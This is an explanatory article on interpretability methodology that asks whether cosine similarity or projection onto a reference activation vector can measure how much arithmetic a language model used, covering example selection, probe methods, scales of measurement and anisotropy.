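# Can activation similarity measure how much of a capability a model used?

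## What "how much of a capability was used" could mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Between reading the text and making the prediction it computes a great many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, record those numbers and look for patterns that accompany particular abilities. One proposal is to use the recordings as a gauge. If a model's internal numbers on a new text resemble the ones it produced while doing arithmetic, the degree of resemblance might show how much arithmetic it did this time. The procedure has five steps:

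1. Collect positive examples, which call on the capability, and negative examples, which do not.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Build one reference vector from the recordings, for instance by subtracting the average of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones.
4. Run the model on a new text and compute how closely its activation matches the reference vector.
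5. Read the result as an amount, so that 0.6 means more arithmetic than 0.3, and perhaps twice as much.

The first four steps are calculation. The fifth is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even if everything before it went well.

### Activations, directions and two kinds of score

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position, treated as a vector in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A text therefore has many activations, and which vector you get depends on the layer and position you pick.

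The procedure also assumes that arithmetic has its own direction in activation space, so that it makes sense to ask how far an activation points that way. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) gives the usual definition of a feature as a direction in activation space that encodes an interpretable concept. But arithmetic is something a model does, often over several layers, and a direction that encodes the concept of arithmetic need not be where the model computes sums.

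To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The total is the dot product. If the reference vector has length one, the dot product is the projection: how far the activation extends in the reference direction. Cosine similarity goes further and divides out both lengths:

cos(a, r) = (a · r) / (‖a‖ ‖r‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to check how well a steering vector agrees with the individual examples used to make it.

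A reference vector (1, 0) and an activation (0.8, 0.6) both have length one, so the projection and the cosine are both 0.8. Making the activation five times longer gives (4, 3), which raises the projection to 4 but leaves the cosine at 0.8. Kulkarni (2026) uses the same numbers in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* and warns that a weak and a strong response to a medical treatment can have the same pattern, so they look identical under a measure that keeps only the pattern. Similarly, if an activation's length reflects the amount of arithmetic, cosine similarity discards that information.

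### The running example: word problems

Suppose the capability is arithmetic and the texts are word problems, such as how much someone earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The number of steps in a problem roughly measures how much arithmetic it needs. Problems in GSM8K, a widely used collection, take two to eight steps, while those in SVAMP, another collection, take one.

However, solving a word problem requires setting up the calculation as well as doing it. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested these skills separately. In one version of the task, the model had to give the final number. In another, it had to give only the unsolved expression, 12 × (50/60), and in a third, it had to do the calculation with no story. When Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models couldn't write out their working, they made more mistakes in calculating than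 in setting up the problem. Letting them write it out raised accuracy by 58.7 percentage points on average when they were given just the calculation, but by only 6.7 points when they had to set up problems with letters in place of numbers.

The two skills also appeared in different layers of the network. In Llama-3 8B, on problems of one or two steps, the choice of operation reached the last token position around layers 13 and 14, the numbers to combine arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the output of one of the earlier layers with that layer's output from a subtraction problem, the model computed 5 − 3 instead of 5 + 3.

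*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks from capabilities. One task can require several capabilities, a failure on a reasoning task may be a failure of memory or attention, and two capabilities can appear in the same tasks without one supporting the other. A reference vector built from word problems is a vector for that task, so it may also reflect reading comprehension, dollar amounts and the habit of ending on a number.

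### Four different amounts

"The model used a lot of arithmetic here" can mean at least four things.

"How much of a capability was used" can mean how much of the text is about a topic, such as arithmetic. A reader can determine that without looking inside the model.

The phrase can mean how strongly the activations represent arithmetic. This meaning is the closest to what a similarity score computes, for one layer and one position at a time.

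It can mean how much the output depended on the capability, or how different the output would have been without it. This is the ordinary sense of "use", and the one that matters for explaining why a model gave its answer. Because it is a causal claim, checking it requires intervening on the network, as in the overwriting experiment above.

Or it can be about the share of computation, the part of the network's work that went into arithmetic.

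A model can write about arithmetic without doing any. Every paragraph of a short history of long division will concern arithmetic, so the activations may well show strong traces of numbers and calculation. But the essay requires no sums, and a model that had lost the ability to add could probably write it just as well. Conversely, a bus timetable with a departure every 17 minutes doesn't mention arithmetic, but predicting the next entry requires addition. If the answer to a word problem is printed a few lines earlier, the model might calculate it or copy it, and a strong trace of arithmetic in its activations would not settle which. The expression-only condition in Cheng and colleagues is a more controlled version of the essay example, because it keeps the story and the numbers the same while removing the need to calculate. A score that is equal with and without that need is tracking the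 topic, or perhaps the setting up of the problem, rather than the calculation.

The share of computation looks like the easiest of these amounts to measure, because parts of a network can be counted. *Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025) scores each neuron by how much it promotes the model's output and keeps the top few percent in every layer. It then divides the number of distinct neurons kept across a set of tasks by the total number of neurons. The paper treats this ratio, the Model Utilization Index, as a measure of effort, and finds that better performance goes with a lower index. By this measure, a stronger model doing the same sums has "used" less, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would expect the word to mean. The index also covers everything the model did on the tasks, so finding the share that belonged to arithmetic would require another method to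 separate out those neurons.

"How much" could also mean how many layers the model used, if longer calculations used more of them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that later steps of an arithmetic calculation did not use more depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports much the same for Qwen2.5 models, whose effective depth stayed about level from easy text to contest mathematics, though its measures of depth are somewhat unstable. Newer evidence is mixed. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), small models finetuned on a relational reasoning task reached plausible answers earlier on easier items, but only when the training made no effort to preserve their general language ability. So the share of layers used can depend on the demands of the task in some models, but not necessarily in others.

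### Loaded, used and useful

Research on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions, has a similar ambiguity. A "skill" in this research is a stored set of instructions or a small program that an agent can fetch when needed. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how studies measure the benefit of such skills and separates five levels: exposure (the agent can see the skill), retrieval (a search ranks it highly), activation (the agent loads or runs it), use (the agent follows it) and outcome (whether the task succeeds and what resources it uses). This sense of "activation" is unrelated to activation vectors. The distinctions still apply here because each level is a different quantity, so a study that estimates one has not necessarily estimated the others.

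Activation and influence can differ widely. In one comparison that Zhang describes, a simple search baseline loaded a skill every time and a system called SkillApt did so in 31.5% of cases, yet both had an accuracy of 0.838. About two thirds of the baseline's activations therefore made no difference to the overall score. A skill can also have influence without being opened, since its name and description in the prompt may change an agent's behaviour.

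*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) shows that comparing tasks where a model fetched a skill with tasks where it did not can be misleading. Cho and Park tested 17 models on coding and mathematics, running each task once with a skill library and once without. On one sample of 80 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 did 31.6 percentage points better on tasks where it fetched a skill than on tasks where it did not. But on the tasks where it fetched one, it did 9.1 points worse than it had done on those same tasks without the library. Cho and Park attribute such reversals to selection, because the tasks on which a model chooses to fetch skills may be easier.

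Even running the same task twice, with and without the library, doesn't isolate the effect of use, as an example from Zhang shows. Suppose every run has a 50% chance of success, the library has no effect, and the agent happens to fetch a skill in exactly the runs that will succeed. Those runs have a 100% success rate, compared with 50% for independent runs without the library, so the library would appear to raise success by 50 percentage points.

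Sorting a model's answers by their arithmetic score raises the same problem. High scores might go with correct answers because the model calculated, or because easy problems produce both clean activations and correct answers. "Dependence" also needs a definition. An answer may depend on arithmetic at one token, with the rest of the network left unchanged, or on the model having any arithmetic ability at all. These two kinds of dependence can differ, so it must be clear which one each later test of use estimates.

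### What kind of number is it?

Even if we distinguish the four amounts and the score does increase with one of them, we still need to know what we can conclude from the score. The classic treatment of this problem is Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, written after a British committee had argued for seven years over whether human sensation can be measured. One member held that a numerical law about sensation is meaningless without an explanation of what it means to add sensations. Stevens thought that too strict. He argued that what a scale allows depends on whether we can establish that two things are equal, that one is greater, that two differences are equal, or that two ratios are equal. Each successive type of scale requires one of these operations and all those before it.

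| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Familiar case | What it would permit about arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of numbers | Football shirt numbers | These texts belong to different classes |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | This text used more than that one |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | The gap between these two equals the gap between those two |
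| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | This text used twice as much as that one |

"Twice as much" appears only in the last row because it requires equal steps and a true zero, a point where none of the quantity is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C because the Celsius zero is a convention. It also notes that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

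A cosine similarity of zero means that two vectors are at right angles. Whether it also means that the model did no arithmetic has to be tested before cosine similarity can be treated as a ratio scale for arithmetic use. Stevens points out that if a scale is just as useful after all its values are squared, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring positive similarity scores doesn't change how they rank texts, so anyone who uses them only for ranking is using an ordinal scale.

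The other amounts have more natural units. We can measure a topic by counting sentences and a share of computation by counting neurons, and counts form a ratio scale, though a neuron is a poor unit of arithmetic. We can measure dependence as a change in the probability of an answer. The similarity score concerns representation strength, which has no such natural unit.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) object to software that picks statistical methods by Stevens's scale types, and argue that his scheme doesn't account for old criticisms or decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results. So averaging similarity scores may well be fine for exploration. But whichever side is right, a claim that one answer used twice as much arithmetic as another requires a scale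 with a true zero and equal steps.

### The tests ahead

For the word problems, the requirements come down to things an experimenter can check.

The score should be the same for all texts that need no arithmetic, including a recipe, a love letter and a history of long division. If the history scores higher than the recipe, the score's zero marks texts that aren't about arithmetic rather than texts that don't need it.

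Going from two calculation steps to three should raise the score as much as going from seven to eight. Testing this requires an independent measure of how much arithmetic the model did. The number of steps in a written solution is only a first approximation, because multiplying two four-digit numbers and adding 2 and 3 each count as one step, and the model may solve the problem differently from the answer key.

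Finally, equal scores should mean equal amounts of use across contexts, capabilities and models. The same problem should score the same at the start of a conversation and at the end of a long one. A 0.4 for arithmetic should be comparable with a 0.4 for translation, or we can't tell which the model used more. Comparing models is harder because each has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions, so the dot product between one model's reference vector and another's activation may be undefined. Each model then needs its own reference vector, and we need some outside standard to make their scores comparable.

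## Choosing examples and building the reference vector

The practice of defining a concept by examples comes from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked, for instance, how much a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the network's activations for both sets at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier divides activation space with a flat boundary, and they named the vector at right angles to this boundary a concept activation vector. Thirty pictures of a concept were sometimes enough to make one.

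"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" sorted pictures by their cosine similarity to its concept vectors to see what the vectors had captured. Sorting pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector put pinstripes at the top, and sorting neckties by a "model women" vector brought up women wearing neckties. Sorting this way is good for finding out what a set of example pictures has in common, but the similarity score would be a poor way to measure how much of the concept "CEO" is present in a picture of stripes.

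The method also returns a vector for any input, even two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeated the training 500 times with different random negatives, and kept a concept only if its apparent influence on the network's output was consistent across runs. This removes vectors that are mostly noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of the pinstriped suits, because every run uses the same pictures of CEOs.

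### What the negative examples do

Suppose activations have only two components. The first is shared by all texts and always equals 10. The second represents arithmetic and equals +1 for texts that require it and −1 for texts that don't. Positive examples are then (10, 1) and negative examples are (10, −1).

If we build the reference from positives alone, it is (10, 1). A positive example, such as a word problem, has a cosine of 1.00 with it, and a negative example, such as a love letter, has a cosine of (100 − 1) / 101, or 0.98. If we read these cosines as amounts, we would wrongly conclude that the model uses nearly as much arithmetic on the love letter as on the word problem.

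Mean-centring subtracts the average of all the examples, (10, 0), from every vector. Because the average includes the negatives, this removes only what every input shares. The positives become (0, 1), the negatives become (0, −1), and their cosines with the new reference are +1 and −1.

New activations need centring as well. The difference between the two averages, (0, 2), already lacks the shared component, but a new activation of (10, 1) still has it. The cosine between them has the right sign but is only 0.10, because the shared component makes up nearly all of the activation's length. Centring the activation leaves (0, 1), which raises the cosine to +1. However, a text with a faint arithmetic component of +0.1 would also score +1 after centring, because nothing else is left in its activation.

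The negatives also determine where zero falls. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, zero is halfway between them. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the overall average moves to (10, −0.98), which puts the negatives at −0.02 and the positives at +1.98, although neither the texts nor the model has changed. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) avoids this by putting the threshold midway between the two class averages, whatever the size of each class. Another option is to subtract the average of the negatives alone. Zero then means "like the average negative in this collection", which is closer to what we need to measure an amount, but it still depends on the collection and would move if tax returns replaced the love letters.

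### Five ways to turn examples into a vector

In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positives and the negatives, and r is the reference vector.

| Method | Formula | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of positives | r = μ₊ | Closeness to the positives, in total squared distance |
| Difference of means | r = μ₊ − μ₋ | The gap between the average positive score and the average negative score, for a vector of fixed length |
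| First principal component of paired differences | The r of length one that maximises Σ (r · dᵢ)², where dᵢ is a positive minus its paired negative | How much of the variation within pairs lies along one line |
| Logistic probe | r = w, where P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)), with w and b chosen to minimise −Σ log P(correct label) | The probability assigned to the correct labels |
| Recursive Feature Machine | The top eigenvector of M, the average of ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ | Sensitivity of a nonlinear predictor f to changes in the activation |

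In the third method, from *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues pair each positive example with a negative one, subtract their activations, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the line along which the differences vary most. They first flip the sign of every other difference, because PCA usually starts by subtracting the average, which would otherwise remove the shift that the pairs have in common. They found that pairing works better when the two examples differ only in the target, and that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough.

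*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applied the Recursive Feature Machine to language models. This method first fits a flexible, nonlinear predictor of the label. It then computes the gradient at each example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction fastest. It combines these gradients into a matrix M, and the next predictor uses M to give more weight to distances along the influential directions. After several rounds, the top eigenvector of M, roughly the most influential direction, becomes the reference vector.

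These methods can give different vectors for the same texts. Suppose one component of the activation is the number of digits in the text plus an arithmetic term, which is +1 if the text involves arithmetic and −1 if it doesn't. A second component is just the number of digits. Digit counts vary widely, but their distribution is the same in both sets. The difference of means is (2, 0), since only the first component changes on average. A logistic probe can separate the sets better by subtracting the second component from the first, which removes the digit count and leaves the arithmetic term. Its vector points along (1, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the difference of means.

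The result of PCA depends on how the texts are paired. If both texts in each pair have the same number of digits, the paired differences are all (2, 0) and PCA gives the same direction as the difference of means. If the pairs are random and their digit counts typically differ by 10, the first principal component is about (0.71, 0.70). This direction tracks almost nothing but the number of digits, and its cosine with the logistic vector is 0.01.

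The right vector depends on what it will be used for. The logistic probe separates the sets better because it accounts for how activations vary within each one. The difference of means describes how activations shift, on average, when arithmetic is present. Beaglehole and colleagues likewise point out that the direction that best tells two classes apart isn't necessarily the one that leads from one class to the other.

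Experiments by Beaglehole and colleagues also show how much the choice of method can matter. They trained detectors on a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on HaluEval, a test of detecting made-up answers. The logistic probe was right 92.8% of the time, the Recursive Feature Machine 91.6% and the PCA method 77.3%. When they applied the directions learned from question-answering to a more general set of made-up content, the logistic probe did worst, at 71.0%, against 80.1% for PCA and 82.0% for the Recursive Feature Machine. Perhaps the logistic probe had relied on quirks of the question-answering examples.

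The ranking of methods also changes from task to task. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used such vectors to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including moods, fears and fields of expertise. The Recursive Feature Machine succeeded 78.2% of the time, the difference of means 74.4%, PCA 73.8%, a logistic probe 69.7% and ordinary linear regression 50.8%. But when Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to translate Python into JavaScript, both kinds of regression beat the difference of means, and PCA produced no valid translations. Steering success is only indirect evidence of how well a vector would work in a similarity score, since a vector that steers a model well can still be a poor measure of what its activations represent.

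The vector's length is also hard to use as a unit. With the difference of means, it is the distance between two averages, but with a logistic probe it may be meaningless. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on 50 positive and 50 negative images, in a space with far more dimensions than images, and a flat boundary could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts they tried. When the images can be separated perfectly, making the weights longer always improves the fit slightly, so the weights grow without limit unless training penalizes their size. Many different boundaries also fit equally well, and which one you get depends partly on the training algorithm.

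### Which negatives measure calculation?

If the positive examples are word problems, each kind of negative example cancels what it shares with them, and the rest stays in the vector.

| Negatives | What cancels | What stays in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random text, such as recipes and love letters | Features of language in general | Digits, wages and prices, setting up a problem, calculating |
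| Same topic without the skill, such as a history of long division | Talk of numbers and sums | The question format, setting up a problem, calculating |
| Digits in another role, such as phone numbers and dates | Digits | The story, setting up a problem, calculating |
| The same problems, with an unsolved expression as the answer | Digits, story, setting up | Calculating, and ending on a number rather than an expression |
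| Problems the model got wrong | Nearly everything, including any calculation that went astray | Whatever goes with success, such as easy numbers |

If the negative examples are random text, the reference vector mostly detects digits and word problems. In a simplified example, each text has three components, for digits, story and calculation, each either 0 or 1. A word problem is (1, 1, 1) and random text is (0, 0, 0), so the reference vector points along (1, 1, 1). A list of phone numbers, (1, 0, 0), has a projection of 0.58 on it, a third of the word problem's 1.73, even though the list involves no calculation. If the negatives are instead the same problems without the calculation, (1, 1, 0), the reference vector is (0, 0, 1), and the projections are 0 for the phone numbers and 1 for the word problem.

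The expression-only problems of Cheng and colleagues come close to this ideal. Failed attempts are the worst choice for measuring use, even though they look like a closer match. A model that multiplies two numbers and drops a digit has calculated just as much as one that gets the product right, so subtracting the failed attempt's activations from the successful one's removes the calculation and leaves a vector that detects correct answers.

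Because the negatives define the measurement, Kim and colleagues made finer comparisons by replacing the random pictures with pictures of related concepts, using dotted and meshed textures as the negatives for stripes. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did something similar with language models in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. Their "reasoning" vector contrasts questions that require combining several facts with questions that require recalling one. This is much better than contrasting reasoning with random text, but the two kinds of question come from different collections, so the vector will also include any difference in length or style between the collections.

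The prompt around the examples matters too. Zou and colleagues use one template for concepts and another for functions, meaning processes such as lying or following instructions. With the concept template, they ask the model to consider how much of something a text contains. For arithmetic, this would produce a vector for judging how arithmetical a text is. With the function template, they pair a prompt that requires the model to carry out the process with one that doesn't, and record activations throughout the answer. The function template is the one to use for calculation, though its two prompts have differently worded instructions, and that difference can also affect the vector.

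A vector built from balanced examples can still overlap with the vector for another concept. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms covering every combination of valid or invalid logic and true or false conclusions, including a valid one concluding that some dogs are cats. They took a validity vector from this set and a plausibility vector from a separate task in which models judged statements true or false. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.53 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The average between the validity vector and one for a control concept, whether one word names a broader category than another, was only 0.10 to 0.13. Adding the plausibility vector to the activations also changed the models' verdicts on validity, so the overlap doesn't come only from the choice of examples.

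Some of it may still come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the syllogisms by the model's own verdicts. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. The arguments it labelled "valid" were therefore skewed toward plausible conclusions, even though the original set was balanced. The difficulty is worse for arithmetic. We can label a question by whether it calls for calculation, but labelling it by whether the model actually calculated would require the measurement we are trying to build.

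Positive examples also differ in how much they exercise a capability. A model may recall the answer to 2 + 3 but have to compute 47 × 38, yet both get the same yes-or-no label. Davarmanesh and colleagues found this problem in prompts that told a model to play a character. An instruction to be afraid of snakes has a large effect on the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but little effect on the answer to "What color is the sky?". They replaced the label of 1 with a graded label that measures the model's attention to the instruction, which is the weight later tokens give to the instruction's tokens when reading from them. This raised steering success from 78.2% to 94.8% for the Recursive Feature Machine and from 50.8% to 83.5% for linear regression. The result is about steering, but it suggests that treating all positives as equal can point the vector in the wrong direction.

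Good positives are often scarce, while negatives are easy to find. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this in spam and honesty detection. When they had only 1 to 10 positives, adding many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many generated ones made the probes worse.

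Adding negatives helps partly because it reduces sampling error, but only up to a point. The squared sampling error in a difference of means is roughly proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Going from 5 positives and 5 negatives to 5 positives and 5,000 negatives cuts that sum from 0.4 to about 0.2, and adding more negatives barely lowers it further. More negatives also won't help if they are the wrong kind. If the positives are word problems and the negatives are a million recipes, the vector will still represent the difference between word problems and recipes, however precisely it is estimated.

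### Accurate vectors can measure the wrong thing

Researchers usually judge a vector by how accurately it sorts new examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy reflects the model's activations or the probe's own ability to learn. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

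A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. For arithmetic, a similar control would give each number a fixed random label, so that 12 always counts as "calculating" and 50 never does.

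*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a single label, although real words like "love" can be nouns or verbs, and that the ideal solver for such a task is a pure memoriser. Control tasks do catch memorisation of words, but a probe can use other shortcuts.

Newer controls test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. All 50 probes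 beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes therefore used some information besides position, though the test can't identify what it was.

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property. For example, a probe that separates word problems from recipes by their digits would do very well on the real task and could do badly on random labels, which would give it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

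Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how accurate a probe can be without training examples of the intended concept. They trained an ordinary probe on ResNet50, an image classifier, to detect a concept such as horses. They then collected horse-free pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged and used them as the positives for a second probe, so its training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two probes' vectors for the same concept was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

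Some of that resemblance arises because the first probe chose the second one's examples, and a cow mistaken for a horse shares real features with horses. But another test supports the same conclusion. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, and that of the difference of means fell from 80% to 54%. The test is hard, since the best of the ten kinds of vector they tried reached only 61%. Still, a vector that depended on the horse should have lost much less accuracy when the background changed.

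The same check would work for arithmetic. We could run the detector on texts that need no calculation, collect the ones it flags, which might be invoices, football results and histories of long division, and then build a second vector with these as the positive examples. If the second vector separates word problems from ordinary text almost as well as the first, the detector's accuracy is weak evidence that it detects calculation.

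Those false alarms can then serve as negatives in a new round of training, but how much they help depends on the method. Suppose every positive contains digits and calculation, and 100 negatives contain neither. Adding 10 invoices, which contain digits but no calculation, to the negatives lowers the digit part of the difference of means only from 1 to 0.91. A probe trained to maximize the gap between the two sets would ignore digits altogether, because only calculation now separates every positive from every negative.

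## What cosine similarity keeps and what it discards

Suppose the reference vector is perfect: it has length one and points exactly along whatever the model adds to its activations when it calculates. The cosine still depends on more than the calculation, because an activation also carries everything else the model represents at that point in the text, such as its grammar and topic. Call the size of the arithmetic part a. Let the rest, the background, have length B and lie at right angles to the reference. The dot product with the reference is then just a, and by Pythagoras the whole activation has length √(a² + B²), so

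cos = a / √(a² + B²)

The table shows what this does to five amounts of arithmetic.

| a (also the projection) | Cosine when B = 10 | Cosine when B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

### Equal steps in arithmetic give unequal steps in cosine

With a background of 10, the first unit of arithmetic adds 0.10 to the cosine, while going from 20 units to 21 adds less than 0.01. The curve has to flatten because a cosine can't exceed 1. Draganov proves a related result about training in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*. The gradient of cosine similarity shrinks to zero as a vector grows longer, so a small change to a long vector hardly changes the score.

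If the background were always the same, we could easily undo the flattening by rearranging the formula to a / B = cos / √(1 − cos²). At a cosine of 0.3, the arithmetic part is 0.31 times as large as the background, and at 0.6 it is 0.75 times as large, so doubling the cosine here means about 2.4 times as much arithmetic. Doubling it from 0.45 to 0.9 means about four times as much.

The background can vary between texts, though. A model has more to represent when a sum appears in the middle of a legal contract than when the same sum appears in a bare worksheet. If the contract doubles the background from 10 to 20, the score for a = 5 drops from 0.45 to 0.24 with no change in the arithmetic. Across texts with different backgrounds, the cosine isn't even an ordinal scale for a, because it can rank two texts in the wrong order. An arithmetic part of 8 on a background of 20 scores 0.37, lower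 than the 0.45 for an arithmetic part of 5 on a background of 10.

The square of the cosine, a² / (a² + B²), is the fraction of the activation's squared length that lies along the reference. This fraction can fall because B grew, even if a stayed the same.

### Projection and the length of an activation

Projection avoids both problems. It equals a, so it rises in equal steps, and a background at right angles to the reference does not affect it. But projection also grows with the overall length of the activation, even when arithmetic's share stays the same. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the model uses the length.

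Mostly, the next block of the network can't see it. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the method, shows that rescaling the input leaves the output the same. If we leave the gains aside and write d for the number of coordinates, the arithmetic component that reaches the next block is

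r · RMSNorm(x) = √d × cos(x, r)

This is a good argument for cosine similarity. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64, so a cosine of 0.45 delivers an arithmetic component of about 29 to the next block, whether the original activation was 11 units long or 1,100. And when a larger background pushes the cosine down to 0.24, the next block really does receive a weaker arithmetic signal. (The gains complicate this, since they stretch some coordinates more than others. We would have to multiply the reference by the same gains to find out what the block receives.)

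But the length still matters, because each block reads a normalised copy of the activation and adds its output to the un-normalised original. If a block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10, the activation turns by 27 degrees. If the activation has length 100, it turns by only 3 degrees. So length, which cosine similarity discards, affects how easily later layers can overwrite what is already there.

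The scale of a projection also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of parameters. Multiplying the input embeddings and every block's output by five makes the residual stream vector five times longer at every layer. The normalisation steps cancel the change, so the model's predictions stay the same while every projection grows fivefold. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a version in which the factor differs from layer to layer. This requires an extra multiplier on the skip path around each block, so the rescaled network computes the same function but no longer has a standard architecture. A projection of 8 at layer 10 and one of 16 at layer 20 therefore don't show that the model's use of arithmetic has doubled. Comparing projections within one layer of one model is much safer.

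Discarding length is clearly right when training discarded it too. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives the examples of CLIP, which matches images to captions, and sentence-transformers, which represent whole sentences as vectors. Both normalise their vectors during training, so a vector's length does not affect the training objective. The residual stream of a language model is a mixed case, since each block reads a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the original.

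### A few large coordinates can decide the score

So far we have treated the background as a single number, B. In real models, a few coordinates can contribute much of it. Researchers call this uneven spread across directions anisotropy.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity. The cosine between vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four language models whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. In two of the later layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, random tokens had an average cosine of 0.885, and three coordinates supplied 97% of it.

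In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average about zero and typically vary by less than 1. Those 767 together form a vector with a length of only about 21, so two activations that have nothing in common except the large coordinate have a cosine of about 0.99.

Centring would remove the effect of a coordinate that was always 180. To test whether the largest contributors were this constant, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted them and checked whether the same pairs still came out as similar. In XLNet's last layer, cosines computed without the top coordinate accounted for 2.8% of the variation in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, cosines computed without the top three accounted for 23%. The deleted coordinates therefore also largely determined which pairs looked similar.

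Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity were generally not the ones that changed the models' predictions most. The dominant coordinates' values varied with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so a score meant to measure the use of arithmetic could change because of a comma if it relied heavily on such coordinates.

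These models date from 2018 and 2019, but the unevenness persists. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific* (2025) found that the cosines between input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, are mostly positive in almost every model it examined. If the vectors were spread evenly, about half of the cosines would be negative.

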